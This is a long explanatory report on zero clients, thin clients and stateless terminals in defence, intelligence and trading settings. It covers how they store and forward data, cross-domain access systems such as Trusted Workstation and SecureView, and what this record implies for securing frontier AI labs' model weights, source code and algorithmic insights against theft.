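# Zero clients and stateless terminals in classified networks and trading floors, and what their record means for frontier AI labs

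## Why some organisations took storage away from the desk

A zero client is a desk terminal that stores none of its user's data. It shows the screen of a computer in a data centre and sends back keystrokes and mouse movements. Defence and intelligence agencies, nuclear weapons laboratories and banks have used zero clients or similar terminals for about two decades. Frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most advanced AI models, now hold files and ideas that foreign intelligence services and competitors want. The older users' experience is therefore relevant to whether AI researchers should work at the same kind of terminal.

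### One document, on a laptop and on a terminal

An analyst who downloads a confidential report to an ordinary laptop, edits it and sends it back knows about the file on the disk, but the laptop usually holds other copies, whole or partial. The word processor writes temporary files and normally, but not always, deletes them when it closes. If the laptop runs short of memory, the operating system moves some of the memory's contents to a swap file on the disk, possibly including text from the report. Hibernation writes the contents of memory to another file, and a crash can do the same. Printing creates a print-ready copy.

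The *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote in 2006 to help investigators recover evidence, lists all of these places, and a thief can use the same list. Deleting the report leaves remnants in the unused parts of the disk, and NIST noted that several tools could already recover them automatically.

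A later NIST guide to remote work (2016) adds the web browser's cache, where a document viewed online may remain. People also make copies on purpose. A synced folder sends the report to a cloud service and to every other computer on the account, and a USB stick takes it out of the building. After an hour's editing, the report may be in nine places, and the analyst chose only three of them.

When the analyst works at a terminal, the word processor runs on a server, which opens the report, draws the page and sends the picture over the network. The terminal displays the picture and sends back each keystroke and mouse movement. The rules for this exchange are called a remote display protocol. *Impact of Network and Host Characteristics on the Keystroke Pattern in Remote Desktop Sessions* (Kuzminykh, Ghita and Silonosov, 2020) names three common ones: Microsoft's RDP, Teradici's PCoIP and Citrix's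 ICA.

The copies in temporary, swap and print files still exist, but on the server, where a few administrators can look after them. An intruder who reaches that server may find everybody's documents in one place. NIST warns that attackers can use a compromised remote access server to eavesdrop on users and to launch attacks on other machines in the organisation.

The copies don't automatically stay on the server, either. Most remote desktop software connects the local machine's drives to the remote session, as the Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, points out. Someone at the desk can then plug in a USB stick and copy files out of the data centre. A terminal with no disk therefore gives much weaker protection than it appears to if its USB port still accepts storage devices. Administrators can reduce the risk by switching off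 drive sharing on the server.

### What the machines are called

An endpoint is the device a person works at, such as a laptop, desktop computer or terminal. A thin client is a terminal that has its own small operating system and mainly displays work done on a server. A zero client has no general-purpose operating system and no user storage, only firmware (built-in software) that decodes the remote screen.

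People use these words loosely. Kuzminykh and colleagues, for example, describe the typical thin client as a workstation running a remote desktop application, and such a workstation may have an ordinary disk, with every hiding place described above. Computer Hope's *Thin client* defines a diskless node, or diskless workstation, as a networked computer without a local hard disk. Some diskless machines are little more than screens, while others do their own computing and only fetch their software and files from a server.

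One common arrangement at the other end of the cable is a virtual desktop, which is a user's desktop running as a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) on a server that many users share. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Using virtual desktop at-home and in-office (ITSAP.70.111)* distinguishes persistent desktops, on which users can save files and change settings, from non-persistent ones, which are clones of a single master. The system discards a non-persistent desktop at the end of the session, and the next user gets a clean one.

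A remote workstation is a whole physical computer in a data centre, assigned to one user. It suits people whose work needs more power than a share of a server provides. NIST is wary of a similar arrangement, in which staff control their office PCs from outside the organisation, and would reserve it for exceptional cases. It objects because this opens many internal machines to the internet, and each then needs almost as much protection as a dedicated remote access server. This matters much less when both the terminal and the workstation are on a private network.

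### Four reasons for removing storage

The most obvious reason is that devices get lost or stolen. NIST tells organisations to assume that malicious parties will obtain devices used for remote work and try to recover data from them or use them to enter the network. Its two main remedies for the data are to encrypt it or to keep it off the device. Against an ordinary thief, these protect the data nearly equally well, provided the encryption is sound and the thief can't easily find the key. Disk encryption is now routine, so loss and theft alone are a fairly weak argument for replacing laptops with terminals. Neither remedy stops someone with a stolen password from logging in, so NIST also recommends strong authentication, preferably with more than one factor.

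Encryption does little to stop staff from copying files, because an employee with permission to read a file can unlock it, and on a laptop can usually copy it too. If the file stays on a server and the terminal accepts no storage devices, the employee loses the easiest way to take a large collection. They can still read, remember or photograph what is on the screen, and can email or upload files if the server permits it. The terminal limits how much a person can take and how quickly, so it protects a database far better than a single sentence.

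Another reason to remove storage is that malware often writes itself to a disk so that it survives a restart. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the catalogue from which US federal agencies select their security measures, includes an option to use components with no writable storage that keeps its contents after a restart. NIST explains that this leaves an attacker nowhere on the component to insert code that will last. The benefit covers only that component, so malware on a persistent virtual desktop can survive in the data centre however often the user restarts the terminal.

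The last reason is the cost of maintenance, which buyers tend to mention more than security people do. Each of a thousand laptops needs its own updates and repairs. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security notes that with non-persistent virtual desktops, IT staff configure and update only the master. They can also discard a compromised session without touching the device on the desk. However, the Centre lists misconfiguration as one of the most common risks of virtual desktops, and a mistake in a master desktop affects everyone who uses a clone of it.

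An organisation may care about only one of these four things. If it bought terminals to save on maintenance, it may have left the USB ports working, so its experience is poor evidence about copying by staff. If it mainly feared malware, it may have been content with diskless PCs that do their own computing. It therefore helps to know what the buyer wanted before counting a deployment as a success for an AI lab's purposes.

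In control SC-25 of its catalogue, "Thin Nodes", the US government agency NIST advises organisations to employ "minimal functionality and information storage" on system components that each organisation specifies. NIST names diskless nodes and thin clients as examples. It says that minimal components reduce the need to secure every endpoint and "may reduce the exposure of information, systems ...". The "may" seems right, because the information has moved to a server, where somebody still has to protect it.

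SC-25 is also optional. NIST classes federal systems as low, moderate or high impact, based on the harm a breach could do, and gives each class a baseline set of starting controls. CSF Tools' reference page, *SC-25*, shows the control in none of the three baselines. An agency can add thin nodes when its own risk assessment calls for them, but even a high-impact system does not need them by default.

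### Three settings

Governments keep classified networks apart from the internet and from one another to protect the information on them. The US Defense Department's network for information up to Secret is SIPRNet. More sensitive intelligence work takes place in a SCIF, a room or building accredited for the purpose. Some networks have an air gap, meaning no connection to outside networks. This separation is awkward for people who need several networks at once. *Intelligence Agency Thinks Thin* (Chen, 2006) reports that as late as 2004, analysts in the US Defense Intelligence Agency's system used full desktop computers to reach as many as 11 networks, depending on their clearance. The agency turned to thin clients in large part so that one desk could show several networks, and to avoid the cost of running so many servers. Ryan Durante, who managed the programme, told Chen that the savings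 were "phenomenal" and came largely from indirect costs such as administration, power and cooling, but the article gives no figure. He also cited a reduction in security risks.

On trading floors the computers moved for reasons that had even less to do with secrecy. Cisco's *Trading Floor Architecture*, a design guide from about 2007 by a company that sells network equipment, describes firms gathering their servers in data centres and leaving traders with only ultra-thin clients and KVM extensions (long-distance links for a keyboard, video screen and mouse). Cisco begins by naming competition, the growing volume of market data and new regulation as the pressures on firms. Firms wanted their automated trading systems as close as possible to the exchange, because a short path saves time. Since September 11, 2001, they had also worried about how to keep trading if they lost a building, and a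 trader whose computer is elsewhere can in principle work from another desk. Terminals may also have helped banks protect valuable code and client data, but that was not the main argument in Cisco's guide.

AI labs have three kinds of asset to protect, and a terminal could contain some much better than others. The best known are model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, explains why a thief would want them. Stealing the weights avoids the expense of training, which was reportedly $78 million for GPT-4, then among the leading models, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief still needs the model's architecture, which may be possible to infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token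 is a word or part of one). Once the thief is running the model, the developer can neither monitor nor restrict its use.

Weights are also the easiest of the three to keep away from the desk. A frontier model's files run to terabytes, and RAND observes that most people who use them do not need free access to the whole set. A lab can keep them on servers whatever computers its researchers use. RAND's list of 38 routes to theft includes the existence of additional, less secure copies of sensitive data, which is the laptop problem on a larger scale. For weights, though, a firm rule against local copies would prevent much of this problem, so the case for a special terminal has to rest on what else the terminal prevents.

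Source code is a more natural fit for stateless terminals, since programmers commonly keep working copies on their own machines and the files are small enough to carry out on any USB stick. Algorithmic insights are harder to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) defines them as the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. They are spread across code, documents, messages, experiments and staff members' memories, and a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass one on. RAND concludes that they are harder to centralise than weights, although it thinks labs can still reduce the risk substantially. A stateless terminal can keep the written record of an idea on a server, but anyone who sees the screen can still read it.

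### RAND's five security levels

How much this matters depends on who is trying to get in. In its 2024 report, RAND sorted attackers into five groups by resources and skill and defined a security level (SL) for each, from SL1 for protection against the weakest group to SL5 for protection against the strongest. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. The levels draw on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, among others.

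| Level | Attacks the system should withstand | Who might carry them out |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, and hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks of moderate effort | Professional hackers, and capable groups with other priorities |
| SL3 | Attacks by crime syndicates or insiders | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, which can run more than 100 such operations a year |
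| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The best-equipped states, on the few targets they care about most |

These categories are rough, and RAND does not present them as a complete standard or a set of compliance rules. The experts agreed much more closely about what the three weaker groups can do than about the two stronger ones, so SL4 and SL5 are less well supported. RAND has since proposed a parallel scale for algorithmic insights, with five "insight security levels" based on 44 routes of attack.

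RAND leaves insiders out of the threats that SL2 must meet, although it calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level, and includes them from SL3. A lab that aims only for SL2 is therefore not trying to stop its own staff from copying files, so it lacks one of the better reasons to take away their disks.

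## What "stateless" means, and what stays on the device

A stateless endpoint is a device that keeps no user data after the session ends or the power goes off. Any terminal must still retain the firmware it needs to start and the settings it needs to find its server, even without power. Some terminals also store the private key that gets them onto the office network, which is valuable to an attacker even without any user data.

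Volatile memory, such as RAM, loses its contents when it loses power, while non-volatile memory, such as a disk or a flash chip, keeps them. Buyers can ask a manufacturer to account for both kinds on a form such as the *Certificate of Volatility*, which has entries for each memory's size and function, whether the user can change its contents, and how to clear it. ClearCube, a Texas company that sells terminals, gives a similar account in its *Statement of Volatility* (2026). Its zero clients lose everything in RAM when switched off, but their non-volatile memory keeps the embedded software, configuration data and diagnostic logs.

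A terminal left on overnight after a session ends may still hold traces of the afternoon's work in RAM. Even unplugging it may not clear them. HP's *Statement of Volatility* for its thin clients warns that a battery may keep powering some of the RAM. A careful buyer would therefore want a stricter promise that, once the device has lost all power, nobody can recover anything the user typed, opened or saw. A terminal that meets this standard can still reveal who used it last.

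### Before anyone logs in

The PCoIP zero client is a good example because its makers have published so much about it. Its main component is the Tera2 processor from Teradici, which HP bought in 2021. Other manufacturers, including Amulet Hotkey, build the chip into their own terminals. Amulet Hotkey's brochure for a model with four video outputs appears on a NATO website.

According to HP's *PCoIP Zero Client Firmware Administrators Guide* (2023), these terminals have no general-purpose processor and, like any zero client, no storage or operating system. HP's more exact *FIPS 140-2 Non-Proprietary Security Policy* (2023), published for a US government check of the chip's cryptography, states that the chip runs a small embedded operating system called ThreadX. The reference design has 512 megabytes of RAM and a separate flash chip that, judging by its part number, holds 32 megabytes.

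Firmware takes up some of that flash, but a few spare megabytes would be enough for a thousand pages of plain text. Documents stay off the chip because the firmware gives the user no way to save them there. The lack of storage therefore depends partly on the firmware, and a buyer has to trust that firmware, which wouldn't be necessary if the storage were physically absent.

At power-on, the processor loads the firmware from flash and compares it with a checksum, a short number computed from the firmware's contents. HP describes this as protection against unauthorised changes, which seems to overstate it. The checksum, a 32-bit FNV-1a hash, is good at catching accidental damage, but anyone able to rewrite the flash chip could compute a new one to match. New firmware that arrives through the management tools gets a much stronger check. The processor verifies the file's digital signature and,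 if it is wrong, abandons the update and keeps the old version.

After four consecutive failed starts, the terminal switches to a limited recovery version of its firmware, from which an administrator can install a replacement. At this stage RAM holds the running firmware, while flash holds both versions and the public key for checking updates. The government validated the chip at Level 1, the lowest of four levels, which requires little physical protection beyond production-grade parts. NIST's *Certificate #4435*, the record of that validation, passed its sunset date on September 21, 2026.

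An organisation may control access to its network with 802.1X, a standard under which a network switch admits only devices with valid credentials. The terminal can present a certificate and prove that it holds the matching private key. It needs the key before anyone has logged in, so no user's password can protect the key. HP states that the key stays in flash, unencrypted, until someone resets the device. A thief who read the flash chip could therefore connect another machine in the terminal's place, so the organisation needs to revoke the certificate after a theft, even if no documents were lost.

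The terminal may also look for a management server, which administrators use to control the settings and firmware of a whole fleet. HP ships the terminal at a "Low" security level with no certificates installed. At that level, it can get the management server's address from DNS, the network's address directory, along with a fingerprint for recognising the server's certificate. This is convenient in an office with a thousand terminals, but an intruder who controlled the DNS server could direct new terminals to a fake management server.

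At the High level, an administrator enters the address by hand, and the terminal must already have a certificate for the manager. A new terminal's certificate store is empty, so it can't start at that level. Administrators first connect it at the Low level, ideally on an isolated network, to install the certificate, which then stays in flash.

Finally, the terminal needs the address of the user's computer or of a broker, a server that checks who the user is and offers the desktops they may use. Administrators can set this address in advance. They can also let the terminal store a list of the servers it has connected to and fill in the last username at the next login. If the user has a remote workstation, the terminal may also store that machine's hardware and network addresses so that it can wake the machine from sleep. A thief could learn the addresses of internal servers and perhaps an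 employee's name from this data, but not the content of anyone's work.

### Login and the encrypted picture

When the terminal connects to the broker, it checks the broker's certificate. By default, if the check fails, the terminal shows a warning that the user can dismiss by clicking Continue. The connection is still encrypted, but the other end may be an impostor. An administrator can set the terminal to refuse these connections and lock the setting so that users can't change it.

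To log in with a smart card, the user inserts the card into a USB reader and types a PIN. The card normally does the cryptography itself, so its private key never enters the terminal, although the PIN passes through the terminal's RAM. The user may need the card again during the session, for example to sign in to an application on the remote desktop. To allow this, an administrator must add the reader to the list of devices that the terminal passes on to the host (the computer in the data centre), according to Teradici's *Enabling Smart Card Authentication Using Zero Clients*. On the company's newer Trusted Zero Client, removing the card ends the session, according to HP's *Trusted Zero Client Administrators' Guide* (2024). If people need the same card to open the door, they therefore have to end the session before they leave.

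The terminal and the host then agree on encryption keys over TLS, the protocol that secure websites also use. From then on, the host compresses and encrypts the picture, and the terminal decrypts it, decodes it and sends it to the monitor. Sound travels the same way. The session keys sit unencrypted in RAM and are lost when the power goes off.

The terminal also holds the latest screen image in RAM. If no data arrives for more than two seconds, it can display "Network connection lost" on top of that image, and the message stays until the network returns or the session times out. Unplugging the network cable therefore doesn't immediately clear a confidential page from the monitor.

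Because PCoIP transfers only pixels, HP claims, "no business information ever leaves your cloud or data center". The files do stay there, since the user gets an image of a spreadsheet and not the spreadsheet itself, but the information leaves because the user can read the numbers. The same document also describes the protocol carrying sound and USB data, not only pixels.

The terminal also keeps some records of the session. An administrator can look up how long the current or last connection lasted and how much data it carried, and can read an event log. The administrator can also capture network packets, but the capture tool excludes PCoIP traffic. These records could help an investigator establish that somebody was working at a particular desk, but the investigator would need the server's logs to find out which documents that person opened.

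### USB forwarding

USB is the main way for files to leave through a terminal that stores nothing. A PCoIP zero client usually handles the keyboard and mouse itself. It forwards other permitted devices, such as memory sticks and some printers and scanners, to the host, which treats them as if they were plugged in at the data centre. If the user copies a folder from the remote desktop to a memory stick, the data passes through the terminal's RAM, and the terminal keeps no copy.

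HP's *Configuring USB Settings and Permissions* gives the terminal's factory setting as "any, any, any", which authorises every USB device. According to Teradici's *How can I configure USB authorizations for HP Anyware and PCoIP Software*, zero clients also forward devices automatically, whereas users of the PCoIP software on a PC have to connect each device from a menu. A zero client with factory settings is therefore more open to USB devices than the PC software it might replace. HP also leaves USB forwarding on by default in the Trusted Zero Client.

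Administrators can close the gap with rules. The terminal holds up to ten permit rules and ten block rules, each of which covers either a class of device, such as storage, or a specific model, identified by its vendor and product numbers. When rules conflict, a block on a specific model takes priority, followed by permission for a specific model, a block on a class, and permission for a class. An organisation can therefore block all storage devices except one approved model of encrypted memory stick. The host can't detect a blocked device.

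The safer approach is to list the devices people may use, since the terminal then blocks everything else. HP's *What happens when you change the PCoIP Zero Client's Authorized Devices list* warns that the administrator must add keyboards and mice first, or users will be in a session with no way to control it.

The host can also have its own USB rules. VMware's virtual desktop software has a policy setting for them, and HP's *USB permissions* describes a similar list on the PCoIP card inside a remote workstation. The host's rules override the terminal's, except that the terminal's blocked devices are added to the host's list. A strict list of permitted devices on the terminal may therefore have no effect if the host's list is looser. HP advises administrators to set the rules in both places for virtual desktops, but strongly recommends setting them only on the host for remote workstations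 with a PCoIP card. The terminal receives the host's rules only when a session starts, so changes don't affect sessions already in progress.

These rules rely on what a USB device reports about itself. They work well against an employee with an ordinary memory stick, but a purpose-built device can identify itself as an approved model or as a keyboard. If such devices are a concern, the site also needs to control physical access to the ports.

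### Disconnecting, switching off and resetting

HP's *Disconnecting from a Session* gives two ways to leave a virtual desktop: a button on the terminal and, if an administrator has enabled it, a keyboard shortcut. Either returns the user to the terminal's own menu. The user's programs normally keep running in the data centre, because disconnecting doesn't log the user off.

Ending a session is also different from switching the terminal off. HP lists cycling the power as the way to erase the chip's keys that are held in RAM. In firmware version 23.06, it added an option to cycle the terminal's power at every disconnection, which seems sensible wherever several people share a desk.

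The settings and keys in flash remain when the terminal loses power. An administrator can remove them with the reset function, which restores the factory settings and erases the network key, any certificates the organisation installed and the administrator's password. Some private keys that HP built into the firmware remain, in encrypted form. An organisation should therefore reset old terminals before selling or scrapping them, a step that would be easy to forget because the devices are sold mainly on the promise that they store nothing.

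HP's instructions for the Trusted Zero Client require more than switching the terminal off when it moves between SIPRNet, the Defense Department's unclassified network NIPRNet, and insecure networks. The administrator has to disconnect the terminal, perform a factory reset, switch it off and keep it off during the move, then register it on the new network. HP says the purpose is to remove local data and configuration.

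The Trusted Zero Client also does more than decode a picture, which makes it somewhat closer to a thin client. For Zoom meetings, it runs a Zoom component that processes sound and video on the device and exchanges them directly with Zoom's servers. This makes calls smoother, but it gives the terminal another program that needs updates and a connection that bypasses the user's remote desktop.

### Machines that are harder to classify

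Many other devices can do a similar job. The table compares them on three points that people often treat as the same: whether user data stays on the device, whether someone can run new programs on it, and what happens when someone plugs in a memory stick.

| Device | Permanent user data | Ability to run new code | Removable media |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCoIP zero client | No documents; possibly the last username | Normally only signed firmware | Forwarded to the host; all devices allowed by default |
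| Sun Ray | None; the session is on the server | Firmware only | Depends on the server's settings |
| Thin client with embedded Windows and a write filter | None after a restart, if the filter has no exceptions | Yes, until the restart | Works locally unless blocked |
| PC with its disk removed | None inside the PC | Yes, from the network or a USB stick | Works locally unless blocked |
| Keyboard-and-video extender | None | Firmware only | Depends on the model |
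| PC locked down to act as a terminal | Likely, in temporary and swap files | Yes, if someone gets past the restrictions | Works locally unless blocked |
| Laptop that boots a read-only system | None, if nobody uses the internal disk | Yes, until the restart | Works locally unless blocked |

The Sun Ray, a terminal that Sun Microsystems introduced in 1999 and Oracle later took over, is perhaps the clearest case of a stateless device. Users could take a smart card out of one Sun Ray, put it into another and find their session as they had left it. But the terminal could still affect programs on the server. Oracle warns in *Smart Card Services (PC/SC-lite) Issues* that when a Sun Ray restarted, applications that used the card could freeze for up to two minutes.

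A keyboard-and-video extender has an equally strong claim to being stateless, since it only relays signals and has little reason to store anything. ClearCube groups its fibre extenders with its zero clients, so the same things survive a power-off in both. The computer at the other end may be an ordinary PC with a full disk, and the room it is in must still be locked.

A write filter produces a similar result on a thin client that has a complete copy of Windows on a disk or flash drive. The filter intercepts anything Windows tries to save there and puts it in a temporary area, which is discarded on restart. Administrators can switch the filter off to install updates and can exempt particular files or folders, so the machine is stateless only while it is configured correctly. HP sells terminals with Windows 11 IoT Enterprise, and its *Administrator Guide Windows 11 IoT Enterprise* assumes that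 people will configure them by logging on to Windows as an administrator. Anyone who obtains that login can probably make lasting changes.

Taking the disk out of a PC removes that doubt about storage, but it doesn't limit which programs can run, because the processor will still run whatever operating system the PC loads from the network or a USB stick. A laptop that boots a read-only system has the same weakness, and if it still has its internal disk, a user may be able to save files there. Both machines also have firmware on the motherboard that sophisticated malware can sometimes alter, so a restart may not remove the malware.

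The locked-down PC doesn't meet the definition, because Windows or Linux still leaves copies of data on the disk. It can open a remote desktop automatically and hide everything else, so that the user can't tell it from a terminal. With disk encryption, it may be a reasonable compromise for an organisation that already owns thousands of PCs, but the organisation shouldn't count it as stateless.

How much it matters that a device can run new code depends on the attacker. If malware gets onto a diskless PC in the morning, a restart that evening will probably remove it, but by then it may have recorded everything typed and displayed that day, including the user's remote desktop password. An empty disk therefore protects data well against someone who steals the PC after work, but rather poorly against someone already spying through malware. Zero clients and extenders give a spy less to exploit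 because they don't run ordinary programs, although their firmware can have flaws.

### What the user can do inside the session

None of these devices controls what its user may see. If the server lets an analyst open a thousand confidential reports, a zero client will display all thousand. The analyst can also send them to an office printer on the host's network, and the print job will not pass through the terminal. If the remote desktop can reach the internet, the analyst can upload files directly from the data centre, and blocking USB ports would not prevent it.

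Preventing this takes controls on the server and its network: permissions that limit which files each person can open, restrictions on printing, email and web access, and logs that someone reads. An organisation could apply most of these controls to people with laptops too, but they are easier to enforce with terminals because all the work happens on machines the organisation controls. Somebody still has to decide which files each person may open and where those files may go.

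## One desk, several classified networks

Every classified file belongs on a particular network, and each network has its own rules about who may use it. Secret files go on SIPRNet, and the most sensitive intelligence goes on JWICS, the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System. Other networks serve particular agencies or groups of allies. For a long time, an analyst who needed several networks had a separate computer for each.

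The US intelligence community had 17 networks, according to Route Fifty's hands-on review from August 2013, *Groundbreaking SecureView empowers intell analysts, protects data*. Few people needed all of them, but John Woodruff, a programme manager at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, told the reviewer it was "not unusual at all" for an analyst to have six to eight computers on one desk.

Using a separate computer for each network was clumsy but safer, because a computer connected to two networks can carry a secret document or malware from one to the other. If no computer connects to both, nobody has to trust software to keep them apart, and an inspector can check the separation by following the cables. Some offices installed secure KVM switches, which let several computers share one keyboard, screen and mouse. The switches freed some desk space, but the computers remained, and each had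 a disk to protect.

Every network also needed its own back-end equipment. Chen describes an "enormous number of servers and leased lines" running to sites all over the world. An analyst comparing a report on one network with an image on another had to go back and forth between machines.

### Seeing two networks without joining them

An access cross-domain solution is an approved system that lets a user at one desk view several networks of different classification levels without moving data between them. A U.S. Army policy memo (2024) uses the broader term "cross-domain solution" for systems that let people either access information in different security domains or transfer it between them. A security domain is, roughly, a network whose users and data all come under the same classification rules.

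Suppose an analyst wants to read a Top Secret report while writing an email on a Secret network. The report is open on a server attached only to the Top Secret network, and the email program runs on another server attached only to the Secret one. Each server sends a picture of its desktop to a third machine, the trusted server, which has a separate physical connection to each network. The trusted server puts the pictures in separate windows and sends the result to the terminal. When the analyst types, the trusted server passes the keystrokes only to the server whose window the analyst has selected.

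Several things stop the report from getting into the email. The trusted server does not pass ordinary network traffic between the two sides, so the desktops cannot reach each other. Its operating system attaches a classification label to each program, file and window, and enforces rules that ordinary users cannot change. One of those rules stops the analyst from pasting text from the Top Secret window into the Secret one. The terminal stores nothing, so the analyst cannot save the report there and then move it to the Secret side. Administrators also have to restrict the terminal's USB ports, because a memory stick that worked in both windows would let the analyst bypass the other controls.

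No arrangement of servers prevents the analyst from reading a sentence in one window and typing it in the other, and separate computers didn't prevent this either.

The trusted server also introduces a risk that separate computers did not have, because it connects to all of the networks. An attacker who found a serious flaw in its software might be able to cross from an unclassified network to a secret one. An access cross-domain solution therefore gives up some separation in return for convenience and lower costs. It may still improve security overall, since it can remove half a dozen disks from each desk, but that depends on how good the trusted software is.

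People who need to move a file, not just view it, need a different system. *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers* (Mohseni, 2025) describes how staff used to move data between unclassified and classified systems by "sneaker-net", for example by burning CDs. (Chelsea Manning also used writable discs to take files from SIPRNet in 2010.) In June 2025, the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the Defense Department's network infrastructure, announced that it had approval to use an Amazon transfer system instead. The main beneficiaries were software developers. They depend on a steady supply of code and updates from outside, so a view-only system probably wouldn't be enough for them, though it may serve analysts well.

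### Sun Rays at the Defense Intelligence Agency

The Defense Intelligence Agency's Trusted Workstation programme used this server-based design, with Sun Ray terminals on the desks. The trusted server ran Trusted Solaris, a version of Sun's Unix operating system built to handle several classification levels at once. According to Chen, 10,000 people were using the terminals by May 2006, and the agency planned to move 8,000 more to them by late 2008.

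The trusted server varied by site, so a small base might have a modest Sun Fire V240, while the largest sites could have an E25K, which had room for 72 processors. Users could have a Windows or Solaris desktop. Windows remained the main choice, and the programme delivered it through terminal services, which ran it on a server and sent only its picture to the desk. Analysts could therefore keep using Microsoft Office, which probably made the change easier to accept. Durante, the programme's manager, called Microsoft's product "pretty expensive" and was also looking at alternatives such as Sun's StarOffice.

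Screens were an early limitation, because intelligence analysts work a lot with imagery and like to have two monitors. The Sun Ray 2FS, which had just come out, supported two, and Durante expected this to reduce the number of terminals the agency had to buy. Presumably some analysts had needed a second terminal just to get a second screen.

The agency was also consolidating its servers at about 900 sites into five regional data centres, in Stuttgart, Tampa, Colorado Springs, Hawaii and Washington. It expected to save money by giving up many of the leased lines to each site. Five places are easier to guard and staff than 900, but an outage at one of the five affects far more people, and their terminals can't do anything useful until service returns.

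This is good evidence that a large intelligence agency could put thousands of analysts on terminals and keep them working. It is weaker evidence of how well the terminals worked, because the favourable judgements came from the man running the programme while nearly half of the planned users were still waiting to move. The programme lasted. In October 2013, Air Force Research Laboratory's *SecureView Overview*, a briefing for potential government customers, still included version 4.1.1 of the Trusted Workstation in its list of cross-domain products, though Oracle later discontinued the Sun Ray.

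### Trusted Thin Client in an operations centre and a pilot

Trusted Thin Client is a commercial product that does a similar job on ordinary thin-client hardware. Its best-documented users are military, but the published accounts come from Forcepoint, the security company that sold it.

US Air Force Central Command directs American air operations in Southwest Asia. After six years in a temporary facility, it needed a permanent operations centre that could run day and night. Forcepoint's *US Air Force Central Command achieves secure multi‑network access* describes a system with 1,648 seats, six networks and more than 120 command-and-control applications. HP thin clients replaced about 95% of the desktop computers, and users could see several classified networks on a single monitor.

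According to Forcepoint, the command required the system to be available 99.99% of the time, which allows about 53 minutes of downtime a year. The planners still chose terminals, which suggests they did not see dependence on a central server as a fatal weakness. We would need outage records to know whether the centre met the requirement.

Forcepoint also credits the project with cutting the infrastructure's power use by 22% and increasing audio-visual display capacity by 60%. The command was moving into a new centre and installing equipment from Citrix, NetApp and Avocent at the same time, so it's hard to know how much of either change came from the terminals. The extra display capacity in particular may have had little to do with them.

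Australia's Department of Defence wanted a new desktop for roughly 100,000 users as part of an effort to consolidate its data centres. About 15% of those users needed the Defence Secret Network and the Defence Restricted Network at the same time. According to Forcepoint's *Australia's Department of Defence achieves secure multilevel desktop access*, the department tried Trusted Thin Client with 500 people at 14 sites, and the pilot gave them stable and responsive access to both networks. They could also print, which is often awkward in systems that keep networks apart.

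Forcepoint credits the project with "significant cost savings" in its title, but the savings depended on a wider rollout that was still to come. A pilot with 500 people, or one in 200 of the planned users, can show that the software works, but not much about what happens when 100,000 people log in on a Monday morning. The 15% figure also means that around 85,000 of the department's users did not need two networks at once, so the case for giving them a terminal had to rest on cheaper administration and keeping files off the desk.

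Everfox now sells the product and advertises in *Trusted Thin Client* that the software can grow to more than 60 networks and 100,000 users. Those figures are claimed capacity, not a count of actual users. The software can run on thin-client hardware, on PCs, and inside a virtual machine on another operating system, so a site that uses it may still have disks at its desks.

*The implementation of a thin client in the Department of Defense network system*, a 2013 master's project by Sung Ju In, discusses the drawbacks more independently. It favours thin clients but collects several objections from earlier white papers. Work stops when the connection to the server fails, and demanding programs, such as those for computer-aided design, may run poorly. Users may also resent losing control of their machines, down to the choice of screensaver, and some may be less effective if they can't install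 the programs they need. The restriction on programs matters more than the one on screensavers, especially for people who write software.

The project also describes the Defense Department's networks in 2013 as mainly conventional, with processing and storage on individual desktops. Thousands of people in the department used terminals, but they were still a minority.

### SecureView and the case for a full PC

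In 2010, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, asked for a workstation that could show several networks without making analysts do all their work on a distant server. It gave the job to the Air Force Research Laboratory in Rome, New York. The laboratory also managed the Trusted Workstation programme, so it knew the terminal approach well when it developed a rival.

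According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's briefing, the workstation had to handle highly sensitive data with "zero tolerance for data exfiltration" (data leaving without permission), run high-performance applications, be ready for a new user within four hours and place little burden on the agency hosting it. The laboratory had less than ten months to deliver. Route Fifty gives streaming video as an example of the high-performance work. The need to stream video is a reasonable objection to terminals, because a remote desktop has to compress every changing frame and send it over the network.

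After comparing more than a dozen options over six months, the laboratory chose a hypervisor, a program that divides one physical computer into several virtual machines. The type it chose runs directly on the hardware, underneath Windows or any other operating system. The laboratory worked with Citrix to harden an existing product, XenClient, and called the resulting government system SecureView. An analyst's PC might have one virtual machine for SIPRNet, another for JWICS and a third for the unclassified network. Each has its own operating system and programs, and they all run on the PC's processor.

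The designers assumed that attackers would sometimes take over one of these virtual machines, so they concentrated on keeping an attacker inside it. Intel's processors give each virtual machine its own memory and stop devices such as network cards from reading or writing outside the memory assigned to them. The network drivers run in their own virtual machine, where a compromised driver can do less damage. Two other sets of rules limit what the hypervisor and its supporting virtual machines may do. Traffic for each network leaves the PC in a separate encrypted tunnel, so a single cable can serve all the networks.

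SecureView also checks its core software each time the computer starts. During installation, it measures that software and saves the results in a security chip on the motherboard. At each later start, the processor measures the software again, and the chip releases the encryption keys only if the results match. If someone has altered the software, the virtual machines stay locked. This check is considerably stronger than the checksum that a PCoIP zero client runs on its own firmware at power-on, although SecureView has far more software to check.

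The Route Fifty reviewer tried version 2.0 on a laptop showing four feeds at once. A film, live video and a 3D presentation played in the background while a user typed in a simulated Top Secret document. The reviewer tried to copy data between them and failed, because each virtual machine has its own clipboard with no connection to the others. The background windows were pixel copies, so the Top Secret virtual machine never handled the video itself. The demonstration took place at Citrix's offices with Woodruff present, so it was a test of ordinary use rather than an attempt to break in.

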